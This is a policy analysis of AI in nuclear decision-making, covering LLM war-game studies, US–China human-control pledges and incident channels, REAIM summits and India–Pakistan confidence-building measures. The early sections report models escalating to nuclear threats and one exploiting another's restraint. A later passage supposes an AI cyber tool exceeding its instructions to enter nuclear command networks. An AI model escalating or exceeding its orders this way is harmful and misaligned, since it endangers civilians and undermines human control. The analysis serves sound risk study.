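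Developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies, and Payne expected his results to become outdated quickly. Someone choosing software for a defence ministry could reasonably question whether the studies are still useful.

Some patterns recur across companies and versions. Models from several developers have escalated in games since 2024. In the 2026 benchmark, all eight models threatened nuclear force far more readily than they used it, and seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. A buyer can test a new product for the same patterns without knowing their cause.

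The studies also show differences between models that a buyer would otherwise miss. The share of nuclear threats and strikes ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its caution. A model that does well in one area may also do poorly in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven.

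*The Prompt War* (2025) makes a case for simple tests. In a long war game, each move changes the next, so it is hard to tell what caused an escalation. The study instead varied seven details of a short story about military intervention, such as the number of civilian casualties, and ran each version 100 times. This can show which detail changes a model's answer, but it leaves out the bluffing and misreading that make real crises dangerous. A buyer would want both war games and simple tests, run on the finished system with its own documents and instructions, because the documents and instructions can change the system's behaviour as much as the choice of model.

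### Buying because a rival has bought

A state that adopts decision support mainly to keep up with a rival has a reason to skip such tests, because they take time. It may also give officers the software after only a short course. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that this is the worst amount of training, since people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much. Their survey did not cover India or Pakistan, but there is no obvious reason why officers there would be less prone to this.

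Testing its own system would give the state only part of the information it needs. In Payne's games, the danger depended on which models played each other. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts. Claude also learned to exploit GPT-5.2's restraint when there was no deadline. A government will rarely know which model its rival uses or what instructions that model has been given.

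Suppose that two rivals each have software that recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises, and that leaders who would not otherwise have made a threat follow this advice 30% of the time. Each country then makes an unnecessary threat in 6% of crises. If the two act independently, at least one of them does so in about 12% of crises, so the second country to buy the software nearly doubles the risk, even if its software is no worse than its rival's.

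A government might accept that risk if it believed automation made its threats more convincing. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could seem more credible because people had less control. A weaker state facing a stronger neighbour might find that added credibility attractive.

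## Pledges of human control and the US–China talks

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". This was the first joint commitment by the United States and China about AI and nuclear weapons. Restraint may spread from one rivalry to another, as weapons sometimes do, and by late 2026 India and Pakistan had had two years to follow the example.

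### What the Lima sentence covers

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could read a computer's assessment of an attack, choose from a computer's list of responses and give the order two minutes later without breaking the promise. The American promise of 2022 also covers the work of informing the president. Biden and Xi did not specify who the human must be, so a general with authority to launch could make the decision instead of a president. Their statement also does not apply to conventional weapons, so either country may still use AI to find the other's missile launchers and bomb them.

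The promise required little of either country. Neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and China, which keeps most of its warheads in storage, had little use for automated launch. The promise can still be useful, because an officer who objects to automating part of the command system can cite it, and a government that wanted to drop it would face pressure to explain why.

The Lima statement is also a fairly good example of a rule spreading between nuclear rivals. The United States, Britain and France made the broader promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China accepted part of it six months later, but Russia did not join.

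### Four versions of human control

Since Lima, officials have described human control in several ways.

| Date | Source | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| September 2026 | Chinese account of the Trump–Xi meeting | AI in general |
| November 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Military decisions that use AI (people should "always be involved") |

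In its white paper, China returned to its older phrase "relevant weapon systems", which is wider than the Lima wording because it can include drones and conventional missiles. It may also be narrower, because a program that combines satellite and radar warnings is not a weapon, and China can decide for itself which systems are relevant. The change in wording does not prove that Beijing has retreated from Lima. In October 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV still listed the Lima sentence among the two countries' agreements, in a programme that a Chinese news site republished (水母网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), roughly "A turning point for AI in China and the US?").

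Bessent's version is the broadest. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he meant this strictly, the United States would have to change some of its plans. The Pentagon wants Golden Dome's command system to become more automated as a missile attack speeds up, and its directive on autonomous weapons allows a weapon to operate by itself once a commander has deployed it. "Involved" is more likely a loose term that also covers an officer who switches a system on and watches it work.

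Bessent was also one official describing a private conversation on television. The Lima sentence has a stronger basis because both governments have repeated it.

### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

US and Chinese officials have held two meetings that were each described as a first dialogue on AI. Both governments used that description for the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that September China's commerce ministry announced a first dialogue. It took place during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

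Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes Bessent as saying he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

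Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but their accounts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the two sides agreed on "the establishment" of the dialogue and that the next exchange will occur "in November 2026". A separate Chinese account adds that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse, statements absent from the White House's passage on the dialogue.

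The White House also calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for all AI. A Chinese official could reasonably take the term to mean only machines that are smarter than people. The difference might matter after an accident, because a program that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship would fit the first meaning but not the second. Software of that kind is the most likely to cause trouble between two navies.

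Neither announcement defines an incident. On 19 September CNN reported that the US military had begun preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report identified its cargo as nuclear material. Shortly before the operation, officers rechecked the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. 水母网 carries CCTV's retelling, and Chinese state television has an interest in American mistakes, but the retelling includes comments by CNN's reporter. People controlled every decision in this case, but they nearly acted on a false report without knowing that software had helped to write it. If the ship had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted to hear about the error, but it is unclear whether the United States would have had to report a mistake that it caught in time.

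The two sides also give different meanings to "strategic stability", a phrase that appears in both governments' accounts of the May summit. Nuclear specialists use it to mean that neither side can gain by striking first. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found that Washington used the phrase to advertise practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. Both governments can endorse the phrase and still disagree about whether a missile shield violates it.

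### Did the November exchange happen?

Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent said they had discussed military AI.

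There is no clear public evidence that AI officials met separately that month. The two countries kept to their timetable if a conversation between the leaders counts as an exchange, but they may have missed it if the dialogue was meant to bring together people who know how the systems work.

It is also uncertain whether the incident channel has started operating. In early October, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it had. More than a month later, Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

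The channel grew out of trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, which could be a weakness in a military emergency. News of a fault in an American warning system would have to travel from the armed forces to whoever runs the channel in Washington, then to officials in Beijing and on to the Central Military Commission. However, both men have direct access to their leaders, which may be more useful than a direct line between military officers if the leaders alone can decide what to say.

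The two armed forces separately agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". China's one-page account contained few details, and the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Around the same time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His position is consistent with the agreement, since an alert channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

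### Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Before the meeting Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons on Earth", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). They talked for about 90 minutes and issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace".

The declaration has two sentences on nuclear weapons. In the first, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had declared in Geneva in 1985 and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had repeated in January 2022. In the second, they promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*,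 points out that this dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. By contrast, Reagan and Gorbachev in 1987 welcomed an agreement to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, which gave officials an office and tasks to carry out.

Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply, and the leaders announced no plans for arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The declaration does not limit warheads, missiles or missile defences. It came nine months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired.

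Shenzhen was also an opportunity to get Russia to join the Lima promise, and the three leaders could easily have added one sentence on human control. Croucher's list of subjects includes UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. The most useful part of the declaration is probably China's agreement to discuss nuclear risk with both of the larger nuclear powers. China had usually argued that they should first make deep cuts in their own arsenals, and a dialogue about risk lets it take part without accepting limits.

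### Who has endorsed what

Larger groups of governments have also tried to agree on rules for military AI, mainly through a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a general call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries endorsed. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a declaration that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

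| State | The Hague, 2023 | UN vote on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | For | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Abstained | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| India | Did not endorse | Against | Did not endorse | Not confirmed |
| Pakistan | Endorsed | For | Endorsed | Not confirmed |

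The Seoul blueprint matters most for nuclear weapons because it calls for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, almost the same words the United States used in its 2022 promise. By endorsing it, Pakistan accepted a broader commitment than Xi did two months later. But the blueprint is not binding, and Pakistan has not explained how it would apply the clause to its own command system.

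China rejected the Seoul blueprint in September 2024, then agreed to a narrower nuclear promise with Biden in Lima that November. One possible reason is that the blueprint was a long document drafted by other countries, while the Lima promise was one short sentence agreed at a meeting of equals. China may also have objected to the word "informing" in the blueprint, which would cover its work on combining data for missile warning. It has not publicly given either reason.

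The American change came later and is easier to explain. The Biden administration supported the first two summits, but the Trump administration stayed out of the third, which fits its general dislike of international rules on AI.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 countries voted for it, over 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. Washington could have opposed the wording, or the idea of countries without nuclear weapons setting terms for those that have them, without wanting machines to launch missiles. Still, its vote makes it harder for American diplomats to ask other countries for more than the Lima sentence. Because there was no earlier resolution to compare it with, the vote cannot show whether any country has changed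 its position.

### Red lines for cyberattacks

Some experts want the two governments to be much more specific. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University set out American and Chinese proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a private dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

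One worry is that an AI system built for cyber operations could exceed its instructions, or be taken over by a hacker, and get into the other country's nuclear command network. That country might detect the intruder but be unable to tell whether a government sent it. Because a deliberate intrusion might be the first step of an attack, its leaders would have perhaps minutes to decide how to respond. Defensive software could make this worse by striking back automatically, which the first country might mistake for an unprovoked attack.

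Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants both governments to declare that AI may not, by itself, decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

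The promises would be hard to check. No government will let a foreign inspector read the code of its cyber weapons. Even the code might not show whether a promise was being kept, because an operator can change a program's permissions in seconds. After an intrusion, investigators might find out where the program came from, but they would struggle to prove whether a person had approved the target.

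Still, both governments have a selfish reason to obey these rules, whether or not anyone can check, because neither has much to gain from a program that attacks the other's nuclear command without orders. A rule that a country would want to follow anyway needs less verification than one that requires it to give up an advantage. For the same reason, the red lines would restrain little. They leave out software that tracks mobile launchers, which Chinese military researchers seem to fear most and which is valuable to the United States.

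The two countries may also disagree about what counts as human control. Suppose an officer approves a program that spreads through Chinese military networks, and three days later it finds a link to a nuclear command post and disables it. An American lawyer might argue that the operation complied with Sisson's rule because a human started it. A Chinese lawyer would reply that the program chose the target. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries do not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

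A workable definition of human control would have to specify who exercises it and at which steps. It might require an officer to approve each specific network before a program enters it, or warning staff to see the satellite and radar results separately before they report an attack. The two governments may resist such detail because it would reveal how their systems work, and because vague wording lets both claim success.

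### Will anyone answer?

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Either government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

American officials have reason to doubt that Chinese officials would answer a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts. China's military ignored another request in late 2024. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, argues that no Chinese official wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". On her account, the problem is how the Chinese system makes decisions, so a second phone line would not solve it.

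A written alert might work better. The Moscow–Washington "red telephone" of 1963 was actually a teleprinter link, and one advantage of text is that the receiver does not have to reply at once. The American side could send technical details of a fault while China's leaders were still deliberating. Officials could also agree in advance on a few standard messages, including one that only confirms receipt. A duty officer could send that one without asking the leadership each time, if the leadership had already approved the procedure.

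The receiver also has to believe the message. Suppose Chinese leaders think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and Washington then reports an accident. Suppose also that the United States would always report a real accident. If it would also claim an accident after half of its deliberate attacks, the chance that this one was an accident rises from 50% to 67%. If it would lie after every attack, the chance stays at 50%. If it would lie after only one attack in ten, the chance rises to 91%.

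A sender can make its message more believable by doing something an attacker would not want to do, such as shutting the program down and handing over the information needed to remove it. If the United States did this, it would lose a cyber weapon, which is a real loss but a small one compared with a nuclear crisis.

### The case for confidence-building measures

Lonergan thinks people wrongly judge such agreements as arms control. She regards them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or advance notice, that lower the chance of misreading a rival. The September agreements are worthless as arms control because they contain no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI. Lonergan would ask whether they make accidents and misunderstandings less likely to lead to war.

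She argues that both governments want the military advantages of AI but fear what it could do to decisions about nuclear weapons. China acknowledged in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage strategic stability. A measure that reduces those risks without restricting the competition could therefore suit both governments, even though neither trusts the other. She also cites the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union used confidence-building measures during a rivalry at least as hostile.

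The Cold War record supports her up to a point. In 1972 the US and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships from harassing and colliding with each other, and met regularly to review complaints. Under a 1988 agreement each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. Beijing does not object to notification in principle. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and gave the United States some warning of its missile test in the Pacific in 2024.

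But those agreements concern events that the other side can see. If Moscow announced a test and then fired ten missiles in another direction, American satellites would notice within minutes. A collision at sea leaves a damaged ship. Most AI faults leave nothing that a rival could observe, so even with an AI incident channel, a government can hide a fault or invent one to excuse a deliberate act.

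The two governments could start with AI failures whose results are visible from outside, such as a drone that crosses a boundary without orders, an air-defence system that locks on to the wrong aircraft, or a false missile alert that puts bombers on the runway. The country responsible has a reason to explain quickly, and its rival can compare the explanation with what it observed. A software fault that nobody outside the command post could detect would stay secret, but it would be less likely to frighten the other side.

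Bureaucracy also hinders the talks. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for AI and also handles nuclear weapons. In the United States, responsibility for AI is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. Chinese diplomats may not know whom to call, and American officials may reach diplomats who have little authority over the Chinese military.

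### What India and Pakistan could add

India and Pakistan have more written agreements of this kind than the United States and China do. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January they exchange lists of the sites. They did so in January 2026, less than eight months after firing missiles at each other. In 2005 they agreed to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 to notify each other immediately of nuclear weapons accidents that could spread radiation or start a nuclear war.

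AI could fit into these texts with modest changes.

| Agreement | Present gap | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations, 1988 | Does not clearly cover cyberattacks or command posts | A promise not to let software attack listed sites, or any nuclear command network |
| Missile tests, 2005 | Leaves out cruise missiles | Notice of cruise missile tests and large drone exercises |
| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | Limited to nuclear weapons | Notice of accidental launches by conventional or automated systems |

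The missile test agreement needs the change most. Pakistan tested two kinds of cruise missile in autumn 2026, and the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 was also a cruise missile. Advance notice of tests would not have prevented that accident, but Pakistan could have known what was happening if India had notified it of the launch. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later, and Pakistan complained that nobody had informed it immediately. The two armies had a hotline at the time, and an agreement requiring an immediate call after any accidental launch would at least have removed doubt about whether to use it.

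The missile's flight time was about six minutes, so the call would probably have come after it landed. The call could still have helped, because the danger would have continued while Pakistan's commanders asked whether more missiles were on the way and whether to retaliate or start moving their own.

The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations has a mixed record. On the last day of fighting in May 2025, the Pakistani director needed hours to reach his Indian counterpart, but their call produced the ceasefire. No comparable call between American and Chinese officers has ended a fight. The separate line Khan suggests for drone incidents would help only if both governments told the people using it what they could say without asking permission.

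A ban on attacking nuclear command networks would be harder for India and Pakistan to negotiate. If the ban listed protected sites, each country would have to reveal where its command posts are, and the other could use the list for targeting. If it instead covered all nuclear command networks without naming locations, the victim of an attack would have to prove that the network was nuclear, perhaps by disclosing things it wanted to keep secret. The two countries would also need to agree on what AI had done, and they still disagree about who attacked first on 10 May 2025.

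India might object that it also has to consider China, so it can't accept limits that bind only itself and Pakistan. This is a strong objection to a cap on missiles but a weak one to notification, since telling Pakistan about an accident would give China no advantage over India.

### New Delhi and Islamabad since Lima

Pakistan endorsed the Seoul blueprint in September 2024, two months before Biden and Xi met in Lima, so its support for human control cannot have been a result of joint restraint by Washington and Beijing. The wording came from the United States, but Pakistan accepted it at a summit that China's government declined to support.

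Pakistan would probably have backed such language even without a US–China pledge. In 2013 it became one of the first countries to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and rules on military AI would restrain India, its richer neighbour, more than Pakistan itself. When the UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister argued from the rivalry with India, citing the autonomous munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles that India had used that May.

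India had not endorsed a REAIM text before Lima, and there is no public sign that Lima changed its position. It could adopt the Lima sentence without changing its nuclear policy, which has reserved nuclear decisions for the Political Council since 2003. India seems to object to who writes the rules and where. It has argued that talks on autonomous weapons belong in an existing UN forum in Geneva, and it has refused for decades to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state but not India. A promise made privately by Washington and Beijing is a poor model for a government with that history. India also has plans for autonomous drones, which a wider rule might restrict.

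India's and Pakistan's decisions on whether to endorse the A Coruña declaration would not be evidence that the US–China pledge had influenced them. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration, so India would be going against both powers' example if it signed. If Pakistan signed, it would be continuing a policy that predates the Lima pledge.

The failure of the United States and China to agree may have had more effect than their agreement. Endorsements fell from about 60 in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña, and a government that wanted to avoid new commitments could cite the fact that the two leading military AI powers had made none there. But India was avoiding such commitments long before A Coruña, and no Indian or Pakistani official is known to have cited the American or Chinese refusal as a reason.

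Better evidence of US–China influence would be a new Indian or Pakistani statement that borrowed the Lima wording, or an India–Pakistan AI incident line modelled on the one Washington and Beijing announced in September. That line is too new to have had much influence. If it works well in a real accident, the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations might want something similar. So far South Asia has had little to copy from the United States and China, which still have no formal agreement on notifying each other of missile tests, while India and Pakistan have had one since 2005.
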